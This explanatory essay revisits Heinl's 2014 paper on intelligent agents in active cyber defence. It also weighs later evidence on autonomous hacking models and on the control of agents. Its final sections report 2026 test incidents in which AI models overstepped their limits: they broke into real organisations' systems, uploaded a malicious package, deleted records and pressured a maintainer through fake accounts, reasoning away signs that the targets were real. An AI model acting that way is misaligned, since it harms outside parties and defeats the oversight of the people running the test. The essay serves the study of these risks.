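# Caitríona Heinl's 2014 paper on artificial intelligent agents and active cyber defence

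## What was the paper, and why did it want intelligent agents in cyber defence?

Caitríona Heinl's *Artificial (Intelligent) Agents and Active Cyber Defence* (2014) is a fourteen-page policy paper about software that defends computer networks and makes some of its own decisions. Heinl was then a research fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security, part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the sixth International Conference on Cyber Conflict, held in Tallinn from 3 to 6 June 2014. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (NATO CCD COE), a research and training body that NATO accredits but does not fund or command, hosted the conference.

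The International Conference on Cyber Conflict dealt with automated cyber defence in 2013 and active cyber defence in 2014. Heinl's subject roughly combines the two. In their foreword to the proceedings, NATO CCD COE's *2014 6th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2014), Gabriel Jakobson and Rain Ottis explained why active defence was of interest. Organised criminals and states were getting into networks and staying there for months or years, and passive defences at the edge of a network were doing little to stop them.

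Heinl's paper reviews other people's technical, military and legal work and ends with policy suggestions, such as guidelines for officials and an early public debate. Much of the technical material comes from earlier meetings of the same conference, especially from the computer scientist Enn Tyugu and the security researcher Alessandro Guarino. The military material comes largely from a 2013 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and from a British defence ministry forecast. Heinl's reported finding that AI tools solve many cyber problems is therefore the judgement of a fairly small group of specialists. Heinl returned to the subject in *National Security Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015), a report for the same Singapore centre.

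### Two loose terms

Heinl follows Tyugu in defining an intelligent agent as software with at least three properties: it takes initiative, it communicates, and it reacts, meaning that it makes some decisions and acts on them. A program would qualify if it detected an odd login, looked for similar ones on neighbouring machines, passed the result to a second program and locked the account. A filter that drops every message from a listed address would not, because it only reacts. An autonomous agent also works over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", a phrase Heinl quotes via Guarino, and chooses its own steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

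Heinl's term "AI" is much broader than either. It covers data mining, Apple's Siri and self-driving cars, so some of the paper's arguments for AI are not arguments for agents.

Active cyber defence has no agreed definition. Heinl uses the term for proactive measures against malicious cyber activity. She cites the US Defense Department's 2011 definition, one of the few formal ones, which describes a real-time capability to discover, detect, analyse and mitigate threats. Neither definition specifies how far outside their own networks defenders may act. In the opening paper of the same volume, Robert Dewar, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, defines active defence to include offensive action inside the attacker's network. He uses this feature to distinguish it from keeping attackers out or keeping services running during an attack.

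In Britain, the term has since come to refer to protective measures instead. The National Cyber Security Centre's Active Cyber Defence programme includes services that block known malicious web addresses for public bodies and get hosting companies to take down phishing sites. A government that announces "active cyber defence" may therefore mean either filtering web traffic or breaking into foreign servers.

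### The case for automation

Heinl's argument starts with speed. She cites Costin Raiu of the security company Kaspersky, who observed in 2012 that an attacker often needs only minutes to compromise a system, while the victim may need months to discover it. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, had already concluded in 2010 that military cyber defences should respond at network speed, as an attack happens or before it arrives.

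Volume was another reason to want intelligent agents. Tyugu held that people cannot handle the amount of data or the pace of events without a high degree of automation. The Defense Science Board wanted the US military to be able to run perhaps hundreds of offensive cyber operations at once while fending off as many attacks. But it found that system administrators were overworked and poorly trained, and had no automated way to detect intrusions or install security patches.

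Ordinary automation could answer both points. Heinl wants something more intelligent because fixed designs fail against a changing threat. A rule written for last month's malware will miss this month's, and new weaknesses, new attack tools and outages can appear together without warning. Heinl's sources expect software that learns to adjust as conditions change. The case for intelligence rather than ordinary automation depends mostly on this need to adapt.

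The last reason is that governments and companies could not find, train and keep enough skilled staff. The Defense Science Board saw a "burnout factor beginning to exhibit itself" among those they had. Heinl adds that demographic trends will put several countries at a disadvantage, so hiring alone may not solve the shortage.

Heinl's diagnosis of the problem was sound. In *Active Cyber Defense* (2013), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the American policy analyst Irving Lachow reported figures for 2011 from the security firm Mandiant. They showed that 94 percent of the organisations targeted by advanced attackers learned of it from an outsider, such as the police, and that the median intrusion went unidentified for 416 days. Heinl's proposed remedy, intelligent agents, is less well supported. Heinl cites no trial in which a network with agents did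 better than one without them, and takes a long list of problems that AI might solve partly from a report sponsored by RSA, a company that sells security products.

Most items on that list, such as spotting unusual behaviour or finding patterns across data streams, call for software that detects things and reports them to someone. Only the argument from speed requires software that acts on its own. Heinl does not separate the two, and a reader could accept nearly all of the case and still want a person to authorise any action.

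Researchers are still making the case for intelligent agents in cyber defence. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) write that agentic systems, which act in real time with little or no human intervention, are only beginning to emerge in security operations, and that the rules governing this work are still written on the assumption that a human is at the centre of each decision.

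### One intrusion, phase by phase

To show where agents might fit, Heinl adapts the "kill chain", a framework that divides an attack into seven phases. She takes it from Lachow, who took it from a 2011 paper by Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin. In Lachow's example, an intruder attacks Company A through a server at Organisation Z, which may be an innocent third party unaware that anyone has taken over its machine. Suppose the intruder wants Company A's product designs.

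1. **Reconnoitre.** The intruder reads the company's website and picks out an engineer. Company A can hardly object, since a job applicant preparing for an interview would do the same.
2. **Weaponise.** The intruder hides malware in a Word document. This happens on the intruder's own computer, where the company cannot see it.
3. **Deliver.** The document arrives by email.
4. **Exploit.** The engineer opens the attachment and sets off the malware.
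5. **Install.** The malware infects the engineer's computer and may hide from the antivirus software.
6. **Command and control.** The malware reports its position to the control server at Organisation Z, often through an encrypted channel, and waits for orders.
7. **Act.** The malware sends the designs out. It could also alter or destroy them.

Lachow's "Cyber Engagement Zone" runs from phase 3 to phase 7. It begins at delivery because that is when the attack first reaches something the defender owns. Many victims nevertheless notice nothing until phase 6, when the infection is already complete. Before then, the malware has arrived in what looks like ordinary mail and installed itself on one computer. In phase 6 it contacts its control server, which creates the first traffic out of the company's network that someone might find odd.

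Heinl thinks AI would be most useful in the early part of the zone, where it could shorten the time between infection and discovery. An agent that compares behaviour across many machines might detect new behaviour on the engineer's computer at phase 4 or 5. It could also gather the facts a human needs to decide on a response.

Agents could also help with deception. Company A can set up a honeypot, a decoy system full of plausible files, and watch which ones the intruder takes, which gives a clue to the intruder's motive and perhaps identity. Heinl points to a 2011 proposal for software that would bait intruders by itself. Lachow warns that an intruder who recognises the decoy can start feeding back false clues, and that if the doctored designs leak, customers may think Company A makes bad products.

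The defender can also cut the intruder off by blocking the link between the infected computer and the control server, or by stopping the files on their way out. Heinl includes this among the active measures but does not specifically assign it to an agent. That omission seems odd, because speed matters most at this step, so the argument for using agents for their speed is strongest here.

### Inside the network and outside it

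All the measures described so far take place on Company A's own machines, and Heinl, citing Lachow, reports that they do not seem to be illegal. But if Company A hacks back by entering Organisation Z's server without permission, whether to look around or to delete its stolen files, it does what the intruder did, and American law generally treats it that way. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. If the server is in another country, that country's law may also apply.

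Lachow explores the grey area in between at more length than Heinl does. A company might argue that the control server, by connecting to its network, has accepted the network's terms of use. It might also plead necessity, arguing that a quick look at the server does more good than harm. Google did something similar around 2010, when its engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was being used to attack the company and found signs of attacks on at least 33 other companies. Lachow was unsure that either argument would survive in court, and wanted the US government to say which measures were legal. Some companies were apparently not waiting for that guidance, since 36 percent of the 180 respondents in a survey Lachow cites admitted to retaliatory hacking at least once.

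Heinl argues that anyone who wants to use AI tools for active defence should first obtain legal certainty, even where a lawyer could call the law grey. This is a small burden for a honeypot, but for any tool that reaches into another organisation's computer it effectively means waiting. Waiting makes particular sense for agents, because the boundary of a network can be unclear. Lachow notes that a control server connected to Company A is technically part of two networks while the connection lasts, so even an agent instructed to stay inside the company's own network would not have a clear limit.

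### Where the line stands in 2026

Governments have since permitted more active cyber defence, mostly by the state. In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed legislation on active cyber defence that is close to Dewar's sense of the term. It lets the government analyse certain communications data for signs of attack, and it lets the police and the Self-Defence Forces enter and disable servers behind serious attacks, normally after approval from an independent oversight body. The legislation gives these powers to the state and does not give a Japanese equivalent of Company A any right to hack back.

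The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America*, published on 6 March 2026, promises to promote agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption" and to give companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* treats the sentence on agents as a sign that US policy now sees AI as a means of attack as well as a security tool. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) sees less change and finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. Both can be right, because the wording on agents is a real change of ambition, but the strategy is a statement of aims a few pages long and did not change the law on who may access other people's computers.

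The larger change came on 12 August 2026, when President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It orders a programme under which vetted American companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. The law firm Cooley announced it under the title *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). That title is fair if the emphasis is on "deputizes", because the companies act on the government's behalf and under its supervision. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve every operation in writing before it starts, and they may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone.

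Company A still may not break into Organisation Z's server on its own. It can give its evidence to a vetted company, which can propose an operation. A company that mistakenly hits a server in the United States must stop and report the error. That could happen often because, as Lachow pointed out in 2013, attackers on American targets frequently use control servers inside the country.

In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding argue that the legal basis is incomplete. Companies still fear liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if an operation goes wrong, and Shah and Harding want Congress to grant them blanket protection for the first year. They also doubt that anyone can quickly distinguish criminals, who are permitted targets, from groups that work for a state, which are not.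 The White House memo makes this easier than they suggest by treating a group as independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, but that also makes it easier to hit a state's hackers by mistake.

Shah and Harding think that working out a group's ties to a state could take months, and the chance to act may be gone by then. Heinl's first reason for wanting agents was speed, but under the American programme an agent that found the control server in seconds would still have to wait for two officials to sign.

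## What did the paper expect agents to be able to do, and has it happened?

Most of the tools that Heinl matched to phases of the kill chain existed in 2014, at least as prototypes. In section 5 of her paper in the NATO CCD COE proceedings, she discusses agents that could become "cyber game changers" in the medium to long term. Almost none of the forecasts are her own. Her account of what an attacking agent could do comes from Alessandro Guarino, and her list of technologies to watch comes from a 2010 British defence ministry study of trends to 2040. Heinl herself argues that officials should work out the consequences before the technology arrives.

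### Guarino's agent

Guarino published his account a year before Heinl's paper, in NATO CCD COE's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*. At the time, breaking into a well-kept network took skilled people. They had to find a flaw in the target's software, then write or buy an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Guarino imagined an agent that would do this work itself once its operators named a target network. It would study the network, pick the weak points, devise its own way in and change its plan when the defenders reacted. Several agents could also share what they learned and work as a swarm with no central controller, so defenders would have to find and remove each one separately.

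Guarino did not think anyone had built such an agent. The most advanced cyber weapon then known was Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and it did not meet his definition for four reasons. It had no internal picture of the network it was running on, did not act continuously over time, could not learn, and selected its targets by criteria its programmers had fixed in advance. Guarino wrote that full automation of exploit development was "still not widely available". Heinl repeats the phrase, and the best single test of section 5 is whether it is still true.

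### The British forecasts

The defence ministry's forecasters gave Heinl five areas to watch:

- Quantum computing might increase processing power by 100 billion times.
- Simulation would draw on mathematics, behavioural science and social science to support decisions.
- Vast linked databases would let software answer questions in nearly ordinary language and write situation reports on demand.
- Brain science would yield "neural models" that might give machines some humanlike qualities.
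- Swarms of unmanned systems might act without human authorisation.

The forecasters expected the biggest changes where such fields met. They were looking ahead to 2040, so some of this could still happen. But Guarino's forecast is much more specific, and there is now good evidence on it.

### From a contest to a hardened network

Two years after Heinl's paper, software was writing exploits without human help. It did so in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced in October 2013, though Heinl does not mention it. Seven computer systems competed in the final in August 2016. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove them with working exploits, and repair its own copies. DARPA made the problem easier by running everything on a stripped-down operating system written for the contest. The winning system, Mayhem, then entered the contest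 for human hackers at the DEF CON conference and came last.

A defensive agent was further off. In 2016 NATO set up a research group to design one, with Guarino among its members. The group published its design in 2018 and revised it in 2019. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) imagine a military vehicle or drone with enemy malware already in its computers and a radio link to human experts that may be jammed. The agent has to work out what is happening, plan a response, carry it out, cooperate with other agents where it can, and learn from the result. It may delete software, but only on the computer where it runs, and the designers accept that it might break that computer. In 2019 they wrote that, as far as they knew, agents with these abilities "remain unavailable".

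Attackers had such agents sooner. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, detected a group using its coding agent to break into organisations, and judged that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. It also reports that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, the AI worked for one to four hours, from first surveying the target to gaining a foothold inside, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

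This agent did much of what Stuxnet could not. It mapped the networks it entered, kept track of its work over several days and wrote exploits for the flaws it found. People still chose the targets and had to check all its results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

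In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished the attack three times, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

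The institute then built a much harder network, whose designers planted no route through it. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

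The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could do the same with the released version. It also does not show whether agents can adapt to defenders, as Guarino forecast, because the test had no defenders. That limitation would matter less for a small company with no security team.

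Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, adds results on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The models had to find previously unknown flaws. Irregular sorted the challenges by difficulty and measured how often each model succeeded.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

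GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. The bottom row is a clearer sign that limits remain.

OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability is much like Guarino's description. A model can reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. After early tests of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and the AI Security Institute thinks its own result supports the "Critical" rating. Guarino's central forecast has therefore largely come true, about thirteen years after he made it.

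### What the paper missed

Heinl's list does not include large language models, the technology that fulfilled the forecast. These models, which include Claude and GPT, are neural networks that learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing and code. Quantum computing and maps of the human brain played no part in the results above. Heinl mentions neural networks as a tool already in use, alongside expert systems and search, and as one part of proposed hybrid systems for detecting intrusions, but neither is close to a language model.

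The British forecasters' prediction about linked databases came closest to what happened. They expected that software would one day answer questions in nearly ordinary language, and it now does. They thought people would first have to store knowledge in formats that machines could reason over, but language models learned from ordinary text. Heinl can hardly be blamed for missing this, because the design behind today's language models dates from 2017, three years after her paper.

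A more serious gap, for a policy paper, is that Heinl, like Guarino, writes as if somebody would set out to build a hacking agent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and working independently. If so, a government that wanted to hold back hacking agents would have to hold back models that most people use for other things.

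Guarino also pictured the agent as a program that carries its intelligence into the enemy's network. The 2025 agent instead depended on a model running on Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic could ban the accounts, which it did over about ten days. A swarm with no centre to attack would not have that weakness. Defenders may lose this advantage, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute made that comparison before the jump that came with Mythos Preview, and does not claim that open models will match it.

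### Are people and machines better together?

In Section 5, Heinl also reports an opposing forecast by some commentators that AI may never be as powerful as a person working closely with a computer. The evidence is from chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, he tried pairing human players with machines, and Heinl writes that such teams consistently beat both grandmasters and computers playing alone. Her source was Walter Isaacson's newspaper review of a book by Clive Thompson. The best-known case is a 2005 online tournament, which two American amateurs won with three computers.

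In chess this advantage has shrunk and may be gone. Ordinary programs are now far stronger than any human player. The closest thing to an ongoing test is correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult any program. Nearly all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, which leaves humans very little room to improve on the programs' play, though it doesn't prove that they contribute nothing.

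It is less clear whether human partners still help in cybersecurity. They did in the 2025 campaign, because without them nobody would have checked the AI's invented findings. Fourteen months later, the Astra models needed no human help. But the AI Security Institute compared models with other models and did not test a team of experts working with one. Such a team might have been faster or harder to detect. A skilled human partner might also still make the difference on Irregular's elite challenges.

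So "may never" was too strong for chess and already looks doubtful for hacking. That claim was about skill, but there are other reasons to keep a person involved. A hospital might want someone to approve shutting down a server even if the agent had better technical judgement.

### Companies and governments

Heinl found it "unclear" whether governments or companies would lead the development of these agents, but most of her reasons favoured companies. Defence budgets were under strain, and the US government had traditionally taken close to seven years to acquire new technology, while the iPhone took two years to develop.

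Companies have led, at least in public. DARPA organised and paid for the 2016 contest, but private firms built every model in the later tests. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI wrote its own definition of a critical capability. Governments now test and buy the companies' models. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes work by its cyber coordination centre to test commercial models for defending public bodies. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what they have built in secret, so the companies' lead could be smaller than it looks.

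Heinl got the direction right, but slow purchasing only partly explains why defence ministries fell behind companies. Buying computers faster would not have given a ministry a language model. Companies were building general-purpose models for ordinary customers, and the ability to hack came with the models' general abilities.

One of her smaller warnings still applies. She noted that buying off-the-shelf commercial products could save money but create supply problems that endanger the systems relying on them. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) want the European Union to invest in AI defences and depend less on American frontier models. A government that defends itself with another country's commercial model can lose access to it, and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview showed how easily a company can decide who may use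 its model.

### Have defenders gained as much as attackers?

Defenders have gained most in finding and repairing flaws. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with making both faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. But a fix protects only those who install it, and the overworked administrators in Heinl's paper were already struggling to keep up.

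The agents Heinl most wanted, which would deal with an intruder at machine speed, have been slower to arrive. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called their capabilities "rudimentary". Researchers were then training them mainly by trial and error in simulations, and the agents considered fewer variables than the better-known ones that play Go or video games. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, still treated the NATO design as a vision. He complained that existing tools mostly raise alerts and block suspicious files, leaving people to plan the response and get systems running again. In July 2026, Yazdinejad and colleagues still saw agents as only beginning to enter this work.

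Part of the reason is that mistakes harm defenders more than attackers. If an attacker's agent fails on 25 targets out of 30, it still succeeds on five. A defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a payroll system harms the organisation it is supposed to protect. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The article appeared in September 2026, when software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

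Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had seen incidents in several sectors since September in which attackers used AI agents, often with cheap open models. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. They are cruder than the agent Guarino imagined, and fixing known flaws would have stopped many of the attacks.

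## Why did the paper expect agents to be hard to control, and were the fears justified?

Heinl doubted that owners could always direct and stop their agents, which matters more as agents become more capable. She took the argument from Enn Tyugu, the Estonian computer scientist whose definition of an agent she also used. In *Command and control of cyber weapons*, Tyugu (2012) concluded that software will become harder to control as it becomes more intelligent.

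According to the full paper, in NATO CCD COE's *2012 4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, an intelligent agent is hard to control because it gets only general goals and a few initial commands, so its commander does not know in advance what it will do.

Tyugu described control as a loop in which orders shape the agent's behaviour, the behaviour has effects, and information about those effects shapes the next orders. Any link in the loop can fail or be attacked. His example was the American RQ-170 drone that Iran reportedly captured in 2011, possibly by feeding it false GPS data. If so, the drone could have gone to the wrong place even if every order was correct.

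### Five failures

Heinl lists ways an agent might go wrong but gives no examples. Examples are easy to imagine at Company A, the firm in Lachow's kill chain where the intruder was after product designs.

- The agent may misread the situation. An engineer copies a large set of designs to a backup server at night, and the agent takes this for theft and locks the engineer out. Tyugu thought this failure hard to avoid, because agents work in surroundings that their designers cannot fully know.
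- It may misread a command. A manager tells it to isolate a server, meaning from the internet, and it cuts the server off from the whole company. Tyugu expected this to be perhaps the most common failure but in principle the easiest to avoid, by keeping the language of commands as simple as possible. People now do the opposite and instruct agents in ordinary English.
- It may lose contact. The agent blocks a supplier's traffic, the supplier cleans up its computers, and the order to lift the block never arrives.
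- It may do harm that nobody intended. The agent installs an urgent security fix on every machine, and the restart stops a production line.
- It may form an unwanted coalition. Company A's agent and the supplier's agent agree to let each other's traffic through unchecked, which saves time until an intruder gets into one of the networks.

Tyugu's list had another item, "unexpected emotions", which Heinl left out. Tyugu used "emotions" to mean the priorities by which an agent decides what to do first, though he did not think agents had feelings. He compared an agent that acts on a false alarm to a person in a panic. The name was unfortunate, but the idea fits some of the 2026 evidence better than any of the items Heinl kept.

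In a follow-up paper, *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons*, Tyugu (2013) attributed wrong behaviour only to misunderstood commands and misread situations.

### Why groups would be worse

Tyugu expected most agents in cyber operations to work in teams. A commander would set a general goal, and the agents would negotiate how to reach it. The commander would have looser control of each agent and see only part of what the agents told one another.

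People also couldn't check every joint outcome in advance, because ten agents with ten possible actions each have ten billion combinations, even before counting the order in which they act. Tyugu illustrated the danger with a story set in 2045, in which attacking agents that seem to come from several countries join forces in a conflict that the agents started. He called such scenarios possible but not very probable.

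Programs can also produce a bad result together without negotiating. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes two online booksellers that set prices automatically. Their programs raised the price of a textbook that normally sold for less than $40 to more than $23 million before anyone noticed. Each program was following its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

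### Would the safeguards work?

In her paper in the NATO CCD COE proceedings, Heinl passes on a number of technical safeguards, mostly from Tyugu and Guarino:

- guarantee control over the agent under any circumstances;
- set strict limits on its behaviour;
- test it carefully;
- let it operate only on known platforms;
- consider two-way communication, so that its operators can give it new targets or order it to destroy itself;
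- build in a backdoor, a hidden way for its owners to get into it;
- make it destroy itself if it loses contact.

Guaranteed control is the aim of the whole list and doesn't specify anything a designer could build. Restricting the agent to known platforms is more practical, at least for a defender, who can learn what is on the company's own network. It is harder for an attacker, whose agent has to enter networks the attacker has never seen.

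A backdoor may let in an enemy as well as the owner. Tyugu gives an example of this danger, although he does not connect it with backdoors. In 2011 the FBI, with a court order, took over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a large group of infected computers, and used them to send shutdown commands. Tyugu remarks on how simple it can be for the other side to take over a control server. An enemy who found the backdoor in Company A's agent could take over the agent in the same way. The company could make the agent accept only commands with a valid digital signature, but the enemy would then try to steal the signing key.

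Self-destruction on loss of contact is even riskier for a defensive agent, because an enemy could remove the agent in the middle of an attack by jamming or cutting its link for long enough, without breaking into anything. The NATO group that designed a defensive agent expected that the agent's radio link might be jammed. A defensive agent that lost contact would do better to fall back on a few harmless actions. Self-destruction makes more sense for an attacking agent, which may be running uncontrolled in someone else's network after it loses contact with its operators.

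The remaining options are strict limits and careful testing, which both depend on being able to check what the agent will do. Heinl concedes that thorough verification is "apparently difficult". Tyugu thought it practically impossible to prove formally that an intelligent cyber weapon was safe for its own users. He recommended strict limits anyway, while accepting that nobody could verify that an agent would always obey them. He compared these limits to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are easy to state but hard to put into software.

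### A promise of human control

Part 1 of Heinl's February 2015 report is mainly about physical weapons, such as armed robots, but repeats Tyugu's list almost unchanged. It also points to a gap in policy, because governments had begun to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations but said little about software. Heinl found it unclear whether the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons covered cyber operations.

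Vignard points out that the directive explicitly excluded them, so the gap was wider than Heinl realised. People familiar with the directive's drafting said this was a practical decision, because dealing with the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed rules the department urgently needed for robots.

An appendix to Heinl's report, adapted from an earlier UNIDIR paper, lists what makes a system predictable, including simple surroundings and a small range of possible actions. This is a problem for Heinl's case for intelligent agents, which rested on their ability to adapt. Every limit that makes an agent more predictable also reduces that ability.

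At the end of Part 1, Heinl writes that official policy guarantees people will always control these systems, but that it does not seem certain they will always be technically able to. She had no example of an intelligent agent that had escaped its owner's control, but there are now several.

### Four tests that reached the real internet

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, from many kinds of testing and training, later found nothing else as serious.

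In the tests described in Anthropic's September assessment, each model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is normal in such tests, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. The four incidents covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

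The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation.

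At first this looks like the misread situation Tyugu described, and Anthropic initially described it in much the same way. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

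Anthropic also reran key moments with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model's output mentioned more often that they might be real, but the model continued at about the same rate. It abandoned its original route to the upload only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22 percent of those reruns.

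Mythos 5's behaviour only loosely matches Tyugu's misread situation, which is an honest mistake in complex surroundings that better information should correct. Mythos 5 had good information and explained it away. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it also found recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. The recklessness is close to the item Heinl dropped, because the model gave far too high a priority to completing the exercise.

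Claude Opus 4.7 came nearer to misreading a command. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach it and its name matched the fictional target's. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It had been given no command about scope to misread, so the people who wrote the instructions share the blame.

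The third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the machine, the model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and broke into systems belonging to unrelated organisations. It stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company, but that may have been luck. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

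This resembles lost contact, although the model had lost contact with its target rather than its operators. When Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Heinl's safeguards include self-destruction, but no way for an agent to hand back a task it cannot do.

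The incidents also tested two of the safeguards she did list. One was keeping the models on known platforms. Isolating the exercise from the internet was meant to do this, and Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the isolation had held. The safeguard was sound, but it depended on people setting it up correctly.

Strict limits worked less well. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that a limit stated once at the start of a 30-hour run could have little effect by the end.

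### The British incident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the models in AISI's test were deliberately given internet access, unlike those in Anthropic's incidents.

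Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

Cyber Daily reports that the institute partly blamed its own mistake in setting up the tasks, which left them with no apparent solution and pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get into their systems), because they did not think models with alignment training needed to be told.

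On 23 October the AI Security Institute published a follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not lower the rate of attack, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

Unintended harm is the closest item on Heinl's list, since the institute did not intend the attack. But her list mostly describes agents that misunderstand something or lose contact with their operators. In the replays, the model attacked even though it had the relevant facts and could describe what was wrong with the attack.

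Both investigations also produced evidence against a simple reading of Tyugu's rule, in which intelligence alone makes software harder to control and newer models should therefore have done worse. In Anthropic's re-creation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The British study also found that newer Claude models attacked less. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain some of the improvement.

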